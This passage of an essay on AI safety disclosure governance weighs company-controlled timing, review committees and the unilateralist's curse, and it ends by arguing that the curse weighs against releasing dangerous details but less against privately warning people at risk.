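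In the AI incidents of 2026, the companies mostly decided when to tell the people affected. The outsiders who took part were experts, such as the METR investigators OpenAI invited and the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's papers. Nobody represented the patients whose hospitals use vulnerable software, or the people who run small websites.

Representatives of the people at risk are harder to find for AI than for HIV. People with HIV knew who they were and had already formed organizations, but almost anyone could be the next victim of an AI-assisted attack. A representative might also learn something dangerous, which was not a concern when a patient saw the results of a drug trial. That risk is manageable, because a representative doesn't need to see the exploit to help decide whether 30 days is too long to wait. A hospital security officer and a volunteer who maintains widely used software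 would be reasonable first choices.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee to review each decision to withhold an AI safety finding. Its members would sign their names, and more important cases would need an outside reviewer. The public would learn that a restriction existed and the basic reason for it. If someone contested the restriction, a second committee would review it, and at least half of its members would be new to the case. This would make it much harder for a company to hide a finding. But the reviewers would still be mostly experts, so the people at risk would need seats on the committees too.

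### The single eager discloser

A committee can restrain only people who accept its authority. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with an imaginary group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

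This can happen even if everyone means well. Each person estimates, with some error, whether publication would do more good than harm. If any one of them can publish alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse".

Suppose publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would help. If *N* people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. The release of GPT-2 followed this pattern. Two students published their own copy despite OpenAI's caution, though little harm seems to have followed.

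Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their reasons before anyone acts, although this may be impossible when the reasons are dangerous. They can vote and accept the result, or each can require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

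The opposite problem arises when everyone must agree, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Relman's conditions for releasing an urgent trial result early required the consent of the journal, the authors and the sponsoring agency, so any one of them could keep the news from patients. Giving every interested party a veto over AI disclosures would repeat the mistake.

History also gives reasons to doubt that people should go along with the group. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. They also concede that it is not clear their principle would have improved history, but reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who were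 right better than those who were wrong. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against them.

That second reply matters for AI companies because the model assumes that people's errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side. When a secret would embarrass their employer, employees share a reason to stay quiet, so they don't meet that condition. If nine of them favor silence and one does not, the nine are weaker evidence than nine strangers would be. The vote also excludes the server's owner, who would probably want to hear the news.

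What the lone discloser releases also matters. If an employee mistakenly warns a server's owner about a break-in, the owner can check, and the mistake wastes some time. But if an employee wrongly posts a model's weights or a method for making a weapon, no one else can correct the error. The curse is therefore a strong argument against acting alone to release details that enable harm, but a weak one against privately warning people in danger.
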